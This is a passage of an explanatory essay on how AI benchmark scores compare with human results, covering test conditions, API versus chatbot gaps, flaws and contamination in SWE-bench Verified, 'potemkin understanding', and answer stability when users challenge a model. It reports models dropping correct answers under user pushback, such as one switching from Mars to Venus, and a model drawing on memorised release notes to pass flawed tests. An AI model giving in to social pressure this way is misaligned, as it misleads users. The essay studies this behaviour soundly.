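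Models usually score lower when they can't use tools. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?", then repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. She and Lewis concluded that the models' ability to reason by analogy was fragile. Other researchers replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count letters, which those models did badly unless they could run code. Current models routinely run code, so a test that forbids it may be a poor measure of how they perform in use.

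Extra attempts raise a score. In older image-recognition tests, a model often got full credit if the right label was among its top few guesses, while people usually gave one answer. People can also get the extra attempts, as when Epoch AI pooled eight teams' answers and compared them with a single attempt by the model.

More computing usually raises the score too, because a model can write out more reasoning before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf compare a tight limit on computing to making a student do a sum without pen and paper. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to get a high score on ARC-AGI. Newer models have since scored higher, but a score still means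 little without its computing budget, because a model given $5,000 per puzzle isn't tested under the same conditions as a person given five minutes.

### The chatbot people actually use

Testers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another. Most people use a chatbot, where the company adds hidden instructions and other processing. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions by both routes. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks. They asked each question five times per route. In the chatbots, they switched memory off and started a new chat each time.

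Every system scored higher through the API than in its chatbot, by 3.4 points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for one version of Gemini 3 Flash to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The larger gap is about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both run through the API. On WinoGrande, a test that involves choosing the right noun to fill a blank in a sentence, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chatbot. The chatbots were also a little less consistent from one attempt to the next.

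The systems also ranked differently in the chatbot than through the API. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. So a model with a large lead through the API will probably still lead in the chatbot, but one that beats a human baseline by two points through the API may well fall below it in the chatbot.

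Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the gap. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests, the average gap, ignoring direction, shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing how much the models reasoned didn't explain the gap either. A company may also run slightly different versions of a model behind the two routes, which outsiders can't check. Wang and colleagues switched off tools such as web search where they could, so an ordinary user who has them on might get better answers than either score suggests.

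### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Grading can mark right answers wrong and wrong answers right, and faulty answer keys are only one cause. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to change the code to fix it. The model passes if its code passes hidden tests, mostly written to check the original human fix.

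OpenAI released this version in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier one and removed the unfair ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems.

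At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A programmer who fixes the fault correctly but picks another name gets no credit. Another problem's description covers only one fault, but its tests check for three.

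These flaws put a ceiling on honest scores. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have almost nothing left to gain. (The true ceiling could be lower, since OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with.)

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they could recall about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled the new code and its line numbers.

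Flawed tests lowered the scores of models that had solved a problem, and contamination raised the scores of models that might not have solved it. These errors don't cancel out, because contamination also helps a model pass a flawed test. One problem can't be passed without using the name `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it knew the name from the software's release notes. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On problems like these, a programmer who remembers the project's history can outscore a much better one who has never seen it.

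Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had already reached 80.3%. If every broken task had been impossible, they couldn't have got past about 70%, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

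### When the test causes the failure

Contamination and lax tests make models look more capable than they are, but test conditions can also make them look less capable. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a machine's failure is good evidence of a missing ability only once researchers have ruled out the test conditions as the cause.

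One of his examples involves image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Some of them confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "meaningless stripes". The error had looked like proof that classifiers saw nothing as people do. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a similarly restricted choice, though, the people picked the same label as the machine more often than chance would predict.

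Firestone suggests giving people the machine's restrictions, as in that experiment, or giving the machine people's restrictions, such as blurry vision. Sometimes neither makes sense, and people and machines need different tasks that test the same ability. In one study, people's accuracy at recognising objects from small pieces of photographs collapsed once the pieces shrank past a certain size. The machines' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that they worked differently. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit human vision. When another team chose pieces to suit the machines, the machines' accuracy collapsed too.

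An obvious worry is that this gives a machine's defenders an excuse for any failure, since there is always one more condition to blame. But a claim about test conditions can be tested. If the condition is to blame, changing it should make the failure go away. Firestone himself describes a failure that he thinks was real. Some image classifiers couldn't learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, and the best classifier was still near chance after a million. The labels were the same for both, the pictures were simple, and he could find no unfair condition to explain the difference. (Those classifiers are long out of date, and models now solve nearly all of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, many of which involve comparing shapes.)

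In a case that Millière and Rathkopf recount, changing the test conditions reversed the result. Earlier researchers tested people and language models on nested sentences, such as "The dogs that the boy near the cars likes are asleep." The verb must be "are" to match "dogs", even though "boy" is closer. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences, but the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences.

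Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompt, to stand in for the people's training. The models now did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had been given. The examples may have taught the models the grammar instead of revealing what they already knew, but the same could be said of the people's training. The original test compared trained people with unprepared models, and readers could easily mistake the resulting gap for a difference in grammatical ability.

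### Matching the conditions

A fair comparison would use questions that neither the people nor the model has seen before, which in practice means writing new ones or keeping them secret. It would give both the same instructions, practice, tools and number of attempts. It would accept any correct answer, and someone would check by hand that the grading program had read the answers correctly. It would also handle bad attempts the same way for both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that people in such studies often face attention checks, which let researchers drop anyone who is clicking at random. Researchers who use these checks should also decide in advance what to do when a model's answer is cut off halfway.

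Effort is harder to match, because an hour of a person's time has no natural equivalent in computing. A model can write thousands of words in a minute, and testers can run as many copies of it as they will pay for. They could instead match the cost of the model's work to the cost of the person's, or report the model's score at several budgets so readers can use the one closest to their own situation.

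Some test conditions can't be matched between models and people. A large language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while people have years of experience dealing with other people and physical objects. New questions prevent the model from reproducing memorized answers, but its training data will still have included more contract law, and more questions about contract law, than the people taking the test have read. The model will have the same advantage on the next contract question, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict which of them will answer it correctly. But it matters a great deal when comparing how well they reason, because a model can make up for weaker reasoning with wider knowledge, and the score won't show it.

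## Why passing an exam shows understanding in people, and whether it does in models

Suppose a model passes an exam in which the questions are new, the people and the model work under the same conditions, and the grading program makes no mistakes. Does the model understand the subject? If a person passed, most examiners would say yes, even though an exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions they could have asked. For example, they can decide that a student knows what a haiku is without asking her to classify every poem ever written.

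Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explained why passing an exam shows understanding in people and argued that it can fail to do so in models. They also tried to measure how often this happens, but their measurements are weaker than their explanation.

### Why a few questions are enough

Mancoridis and colleagues say that people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the endless ways that are possible in theory, and that each misunderstanding produces a regular pattern of mistakes. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen poem is enough to expose the mistake.

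Let X be the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as possible haikus and possible definitions of a haiku. An interpretation, f, is a rule that marks each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might hold, so everything in it except f* is a human misunderstanding. A keystone set, S, is a smallest set of texts that only a person with the correct interpretation would mark without error. That is, if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

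Suppose people hold only four ideas of what a haiku is. The table shows which of three unrhymed poems someone with each idea would accept as haikus. The last row is for an imaginary model.

| Idea of a haiku | 5-8-5 poem | 5-7-5 poem | 4-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | no | yes | no |
| 5-8-5 | yes | no | no |
| Any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5, and it must rhyme | no | no | no |
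| The model's idea | no | yes | yes |

The first poem exposes people who think a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and people who accept any three short lines. The second is needed to expose people who think haikus rhyme. Together, the two poems are a keystone set for people, so an examiner doesn't need to ask about any others.

The model also gets both poems right, but then accepts a third with four syllables in the first line. No person in the table has that combination of answers, so the examiner had no reason to ask about the third poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. Each text that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin.

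Let F_l be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. If F_l equals F_h, or is a subset of it, the exam works for models too, because a model that passes the keystone set must have the correct interpretation. This condition is related to measurement invariance in test design, which requires equally able test-takers to have the same distribution of answers regardless of group.

This part of the argument rests on logic alone. But it assumes that a test-taker follows one fixed rule, and real test-takers also make slips. If a poet misclassifies a text because she miscounts the syllables in "fire", her interpretation isn't f* by the strict definition, although nobody would say she misunderstands haikus. A model that makes one mistake after passing the keystone set may have a strange idea of the concept or may have made a slip. The framework can't distinguish the two, which becomes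 a problem when researchers count mistakes.

### Defining a concept and then using it

OpenAI's GPT-4o once clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then supplied words that didn't rhyme for a text in that scheme, and seemed to recognise this when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers.

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers tested seven models from around 2024 on 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and eleven psychological biases. Each model first defined every concept. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and accepted 211 of the 224 (94.2%). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands it.

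The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they judged whether an example fitted the concept. In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit, for instance by filling the gap in an incomplete haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues report a "potemkin rate" for each task, based on how often a model gave wrong answers about concepts it had defined correctly. The rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

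These three numbers are not on the same scale. Classification has two possible answers, so a model that guesses is wrong half the time. The researchers doubled the actual classification error rate of 27.5% so that 1 would mean guessing. If a model either knew the answer or flipped a coin, the doubled figure of 55% would be the share of questions on which it flipped a coin. But doubling makes classification look like the hardest task when it had the fewest errors.

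The models failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks. That figure is the actual failure rate, not twice it, because the researchers doubled only the classification figures. The detailed results confirm this. On game theory, two models have a generation rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, as happens when every answer is wrong. If 1.00 meant that half the answers were wrong, the standard error could not be zero.

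The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. Averaging the seven models' results, with the doubling removed, gives these error rates:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory had the fewest errors in classification and by far the most in generation. A poor grasp of game theory should have led the models to do badly on all three tasks, so the generation tasks were probably hard for other reasons. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A student who understands Pareto optimality well might still need several attempts and some scrap paper to make such a table.

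One condition, as printed in the paper, is impossible to meet. It requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, counting both players' payoffs. But in a symmetric game, the two players get the same payoff whenever they choose the same action, so some number must appear twice. This affects only one of the nine concepts, and some prompts may not have included the condition, so it can't explain most of the 71%.

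When models classify psychological biases, by contrast, the questions are easy to answer but the answer key is open to dispute. The models read posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" and judged whether the writer showed a particular bias, such as overestimating how much other people notice him. The official answer was the majority view of three psychologists hired online. Some of the answers behind the models' 35% error rate must be reasonable disagreements with that view, though nobody knows how many.

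Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether stating a definition is too weak a test of understanding. A student who can state the quadratic formula may still not understand it until she has used it a few times. So they simulated longer exams that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Passing a longer exam made a model only modestly more likely to understand the concept. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. That standard is harsh, because a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

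### The missing people

The biggest gap in the experiment is that no people did the tasks. The argument is that a correct definition is stronger evidence of understanding in a person than in a model, and testing that requires giving the same tasks to people who have defined the concepts correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks weren't too hard, and show examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they selected those examples to make this point, so the examples can't show how often people would fail.

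Three psychologists judged each case, so the researchers could have used the existing labels to get a rough human baseline by counting how often each psychologist differed from the majority. If one of the three dissented in 60% of cases, for example, each psychologist would have differed from the official answer 20% of the time on average, and the models' 35% would look less strange.

Without a human baseline, we have to ask whether people who can define a concept can generally use it. The experience of cramming for exams gives some reason to doubt it. Physics teachers have studied the question for decades and have found good support for one half of the argument and strong evidence against the other.

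### Students who can recite the law

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of whether students understand force. The questions require almost no calculation. In each one, students choose between the correct Newtonian answer and wrong answers that appeal to common sense, such as the idea that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. Most physics professors at first thought the questions were too trivial to be informative, then were shocked by their own students' low scores.

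The test supports the claim that people's misunderstandings are few and structured. Hestenes and colleagues listed 28 misconceptions in six groups and linked each to the wrong answers that suggest it. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices, he was amazed at how predictable their explanations were. Teachers who know the list can write questions that catch each error, as a keystone set is supposed to do.

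But ordinary exams often miss these errors. Hestenes and colleagues warned that students with only moderate scores on the inventory may do well on conventional tests and get good grades. Hestenes also interviewed 16 students who were starting graduate mechanics, and only two really understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces, but didn't know that differences in pressure cause the force. Some offered "very peculiar hypotheses" to explain it, so even people's errors don't always come from a short list.

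In *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (2007), the physicist Eric Mazur recalls reading this research in 1990 and thinking it couldn't apply to his own students at Harvard. Newton's third law says that two colliding objects push on each other equally hard. After a couple of months of physics, students can generally recite the law and most can use it in calculations, but many still believe that a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes on the truck. When Mazur gave his class the test to check, a student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them, "or by the way I think about these things?"

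Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits in the same exam. One was a standard problem that required setting up and solving equations, and the other was a simpler question about what happens when someone closes a switch. Of the students, 52% did about equally well on both, 39% did substantially worse on the simpler question, and 9% did worse on the standard problem. Some got full marks on the standard problem and zero on the simpler question.

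Mazur concluded that students can solve standard problems by memorising recipes. More practice may not help much, judging by the title of Kim and Pak (2002), *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*.

Mathematics teachers have seen the same thing with definitions, which Mancoridis and colleagues used as their keystone. *Different views*, an article in *Nordic Studies in Mathematics Education*, reports that many studies have found considerable differences between the definition of a function that students give and the idea of a function that they use. Students can also hold contradictory ideas of one concept and use them in different contexts.

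The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is normal. In *Better Babblers*, an essay from before ChatGPT, he writes that in eighteen years as a professor he tried to teach a deep structure of concepts, but the median student mostly learned which words go together. He calls these patterns "low order correlations" and talk that relies on them "babbling". He says most students go wrong when the deep structure and the correlations lead to different answers. The truck and the car would be a good example, since "heavy" goes with "more force" but the forces are equal under Newton's third law.

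Hanson relies on his experience of grading essays rather than on data, but that experience fits what the physicists measured. It also suggests that exams can expose babblers if they include questions where the obvious association gives the wrong answer.

Human misunderstandings do seem to be mostly few and structured, but it doesn't follow that passing an ordinary exam, let alone reciting a definition, rules them out. A good keystone set takes years of work by people who know the usual mistakes, and even the Force Concept Inventory isn't a perfect one. Its makers found that students fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason, so they treated any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understood.

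This weakens the potemkin experiment, because people are also known to define a concept correctly and then make a mistake. An error rate of 27.5% can't show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't without a look at which mistakes they make. More than 40% of Mazur's students had the same wrong idea about the circuit, that closing the switch leaves the current through the battery unchanged. If a model's errors were like the students', a teacher could catch them with an ordinary conceptual test.

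### Models that mark their own answers

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a second set of tests that needed no human graders. They asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. Then, in a separate request, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept. They doubled the rate of mismatches, as before, and called the result incoherence. The average was 0.22, which means the models' judgments contradicted their earlier answers 11% of the time.

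This measures something different from misunderstanding. A person who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would write 5-8-5 poems and confirm that they were haikus, so his incoherence would be zero. A student who catches an error when checking her work would count as incoherent. Still, a model that often rejects its own examples is unreliable at writing them, judging them, or both. GPT-4o rejected its own examples 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 31%, while o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

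The other test started from MMLU, the 57-subject exam. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and produce a copy of each answer with a subtle error. It then graded the answers without being told where they came from. The researchers counted a potemkin each time the model rejected one of its own answers or accepted an altered one. The average rate was 0.62, or 31% without the doubling.

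In one case, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote a new question: if my father's grandfather and your mother's grandfather were brothers, how are we related? It answered "third cousins", which is right, and then marked its own answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that the true rate of misunderstanding can only be higher than the rate the test measures. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. If a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, the test misses the misunderstanding.

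That reasoning wrongly assumes that every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept. The model was told to accept an answer only if all of it, including the reasoning, was correct, so it could reject a good answer because of a small slip in arithmetic. The altered answers are a bigger problem. If a model's attempt to add an error changed only a harmless detail, the model would be right to accept the result, but the test would count that as a potemkin. If the error was real but subtle, the model might overlook it even if it understood the concept.

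Careless grading alone could produce very high rates. Suppose a model accepted all of its own answers and caught only a fifth of the planted errors. It would be wrong on none of the first group and 80% of the second, or 40% overall, which would be reported as a rate of 0.80. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL both scored 0.82. The published averages combine the two groups, so they don't show whether these models misunderstood the concepts or just approved answers too readily.

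A model can also fail the test at more than one step. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly and grades 90% of answers correctly, with the two kinds of error independent. When it grades its own answers, it will reject a right answer in 9% of cases and a wrong answer in another 9%. That makes 18% mismatches and a reported rate of 0.36, although the model got only 10% of its answers wrong. At best, then, the argument gives a lower limit of 31%, not 62%, on how often something went wrong somewhere in the process.

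The two self-grading tests also rank different models as worst. The least incoherent model, o3-mini, had a potemkin rate of 0.66, while the two most incoherent, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, had rates of 0.46 and 0.36. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to prove much, but if both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, models that did badly on one would probably do badly on the other.

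### Newer models

All of these models are now obsolete, and no one seems to have rerun either experiment on models from 2026. The closest test is whether a model that solves a logic problem can also solve an equivalent version. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, solved 77.1% of the original problems and 74.9% of the equivalent ones.

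Although those scores are close, the results on the two versions matched only 78.1% of the time. Unrelated results would still have matched about 63.5% of the time, because the model was usually right on both. These figures imply that when GPT-5.4 solved the original, it failed the equivalent version about 16% of the time.

This is the kind of failure Mancoridis and colleagues were looking for, in a much newer model, but it doesn't show that the model has a strange idea of logic. The testers used a setting that makes answers vary between attempts, so the model would sometimes have contradicted itself even on identical questions. They also turned reasoning off, which people rarely do for hard problems. The 16% is best read as a warning about running a recent model this way.

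There is some evidence that a right answer is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a person. In a study that tested both on the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, people who produced the right grid were more likely than models that did so to give the intended rule as well. The study's evidence on this covers one type of puzzle, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

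An exam designed to catch human mistakes supports a conclusion about a model only if the exam would also catch the model's mistakes. This argument holds even if error rates change. The experiments show that models from around 2024 often failed to use concepts they could define, but they don't show that the models failed more often than people or in stranger ways. To find out, researchers would need to give people and current models the same tasks and compare their wrong answers one by one.

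Hestenes and colleagues told physics teachers that they needn't repeat the interviews with every new class, because students' misconceptions are universal. Nobody has shown that the same is true of models' mistakes, and developers replace models every few months. A list of one model's typical mistakes might be out of date by the time anyone had written an exam to catch them.

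## Whether correct answers survive being challenged

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the student defends the first answer or drops it. Extended probing is questioning that continues after the first answer. The follow-up questions may go further into the subject, but in the simplest case the examiner repeats the question without offering new evidence. A student who worked out the answer has no reason to change it, while one who guessed may well change it. Most benchmarks record only the first answer, so both students would get the same mark.

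### How accuracy drifts

A challenge can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, describe repeated challenges with one probability for each change. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the moment, p the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next challenge, and q the chance that a wrong answer turns right. Then

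next accuracy = (1 − p)a + q(1 − a)

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model corrects.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and at each challenge it abandons a right answer with probability p = 0.05 and corrects a wrong one with probability q = 0.20. At the first challenge it loses 4.5 right answers on average and corrects two wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. After the second challenge accuracy is 85.6%. The decline slows because the model has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to correct. Accuracy levels off at 80%, where the model loses and gains an average of four right answers at each challenge.

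That 80% is the stationary accuracy, the long-run share of correct answers when a model is repeatedly asked to reconsider. Accuracy a is stationary when losses equal gains, pa = q(1 − a), so a = q/(p + q), which here is 0.20/0.25.

The starting score doesn't appear in that formula. A model that started at 10% with the same p and q would rise to 27.5% after one challenge and also end up at 80%. So changing answers at the same rates can lower a strong model's score and raise a weak one's.

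A weak model can even improve by guessing. Suppose each question has five options, and at each challenge the model sometimes switches at random to one of the other four. Switching from a right answer always makes it wrong, but switching from a wrong answer makes it right one time in four, so accuracy moves toward 20%, the same as for blind guessing. A model that starts at 10% will therefore improve. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, started at about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and gained roughly two points under repeated challenge, which He and colleagues suspect came from this kind of random switching.

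### Telling older models they were wrong

He and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4.1-nano and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems. After the first answer, they replied nine times with the same message, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". Under "Think again", Gemini's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. In a separate control on 500 questions, they repeated the question nine times instead, and Gemini's accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the challenge, not the length of the conversation.

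In another experiment, each challenge came with a reworded version of the question. When the challenge was "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on MathQA, and GPT-4o's fell from 89.5% to 84.1% on MMLU. Because the tests differ, the two falls don't show how much more easily one model is swayed than the other. Each fall is measured from the first answer to the worst later one, so random variation accounts for some of the apparent decline, and He and colleagues report no error bars. But a 30-point fall is far too large to be random variation. When the challenge was "Are you sure?", Haiku lost about ten points.

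The stationary accuracies are less reliable than these measured falls. "Are you sure?" did the least damage to Gemini in the original experiment, taking it from 41.4% to 36.4% at worst. Yet its predicted fall for that message, to a stationary accuracy of 25.8%, is the largest of the three. The prediction extends far beyond the nine challenges actually sent. When a model rarely changes its answers, p and q are both small, and a slight error in either can change the result a lot. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.01, the stationary accuracy is 25%, but with q = 0.02 it is 40%.

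The formula also assumes that a model is equally likely to abandon any right answer. If a model is sure of some answers and guessing at others, it will abandon the guesses after the first challenge or two and keep the rest, so accuracy will stop falling sooner than the formula predicts. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same formula with a separate p and q for each question, which avoids this problem but requires far more data.

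### Nine reasoning models

Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can check a challenge before changing their answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine such models on 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, the researchers followed it with eight different challenges.

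The challenges came from an earlier paper, *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). Two only express doubt ("Are you sure?" and "I don't agree with you. Think again."). Two suggest a particular wrong answer, one of them while pretending to agree with the model. The others are a reproach, an insult, a claim to be an expert and a claim that most people disagree.

Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, the best model in the earlier study, on a score that penalises early lapses more than late ones. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest first-answer score but the lowest follow-up accuracy. Follow-up accuracy is the average share of right answers across the eight challenges. The table shows four of the nine models alongside GPT-4o, and its last column is the product of the first two.

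| Model | First answers right | Follow-up accuracy | Right at first and at an average challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 91.3% | 71.3% |

The first two columns can't be compared directly, because follow-up accuracy covers only the questions a model first answered correctly. GPT-5.1 first answered 578 questions correctly (82.6%) and kept 98.9% of those answers when challenged. Nobody challenged its 122 wrong answers, so the higher second figure doesn't show that it improved. Li and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that models whose follow-up scores exceeded their first scores were recovering from their errors.

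Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are level when scored as a share of all 700 questions. But the last column still gives no credit for wrong answers that a model would have corrected if challenged. The test mostly measures p and leaves out q, so a model that never changed an answer, whatever the user said, would get a perfect follow-up score.

When challenged, Claude 4.5 changed 347 of its 664 right answers at least once, though it often changed them back. GPT-5.1 changed only 33. In one conversation, Claude correctly answered that Mars is known as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when the next message said that most people disagreed.

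Claude's accuracy over the eight rounds was 95%, 95%, 82%, 78%, 83%, 81%, 91% and 86%. If p and q were fixed, it would have moved steadily in one direction. The most likely reason it rose and fell is that p depends on what the user says. Claude was especially likely to give in to claims about what most people think, and suggesting a particular wrong answer was an effective way to sway every model.

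*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that small models ended up agreeing with the user more often when an objection included a named answer, by 14 to 50 percentage points. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. These two results are not directly comparable with the falls in accuracy that He and colleagues found, because changing one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy.

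### Whether confidence gives a warning

Li and colleagues found that a model's confidence would give users little help in predicting which correct answers it would abandon when challenged. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its final answer, such as "The correct answer: B". The scores clustered around 93.5% whether the answer was right or wrong. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

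Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models overconfident, because writing a long justification increases a model's confidence in its answer. That may be true, but their measure would produce high scores anyway. It averages the probabilities of five pieces of text, four of which make up the stock phrase "The correct answer:". If a model gives each piece of the stock phrase a probability of 100% but gives the letter B only 50%, the geometric mean they use is 87%, which overstates the model's confidence in its answer.

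The analysis also seems to cover only GPT-5.1, judging by the number of questions. That model got about 99% of its follow-ups right, which leaves very few errors for confidence to predict. When Li and colleagues split the questions into thirds by confidence, answers changed 9.3% of the time in the least confident third and 6.2% in the most confident third. Each third had 193 questions, so the difference is six questions.

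### Not knowing the answer

A model that changes a right answer when challenged may never have had good grounds for it. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, using eight recent models with reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user argued for a particular wrong answer three times, more firmly each time.

On plain facts, the models had adopted the user's answer by the end of only 1.3% of conversations. They gave in more often on logic puzzles, in which a list of clues determines, for example, which pet each of several people owns. If the user insisted on a wrong answer, such as that the Dane owns the dog, Yang and colleagues computed the smallest number of clues needed to rule it out. The models gave in 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48% of the time when it took 12 or 16.

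The researchers then used each model's first answers to the same puzzle in other conversations to separate the harder puzzles it could solve from those it couldn't. Models gave in on 35.5% of the puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those they could. So most of these concessions came on puzzles the model couldn't reliably solve. Challenging the answers revealed that a benchmark would have overrated these models if it had marked one lucky first answer as correct.

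Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also took the test with reasoning at its maximum, and neither gave in on any puzzle or system of equations. Sonnet's rate of giving in on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero, but this overstates the improvement because the results leave out replies that ran past the length limit, mostly on the largest problems. Among conversations that finished in both settings, the rate fell by 7.8 points.

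The timing of the concessions also bears on the two-state model. Of the concessions that remained at the end, 84% first appeared after the first push, 9% after the second and 7% after the third. If every answer had the same small chance of changing at each push, the three figures would be roughly equal. Many of these concessions concerned personal choices with no right answer, so they don't directly test accuracy. Still, the pattern fits a mixture of shaky and firm answers better than it fits one fixed p.

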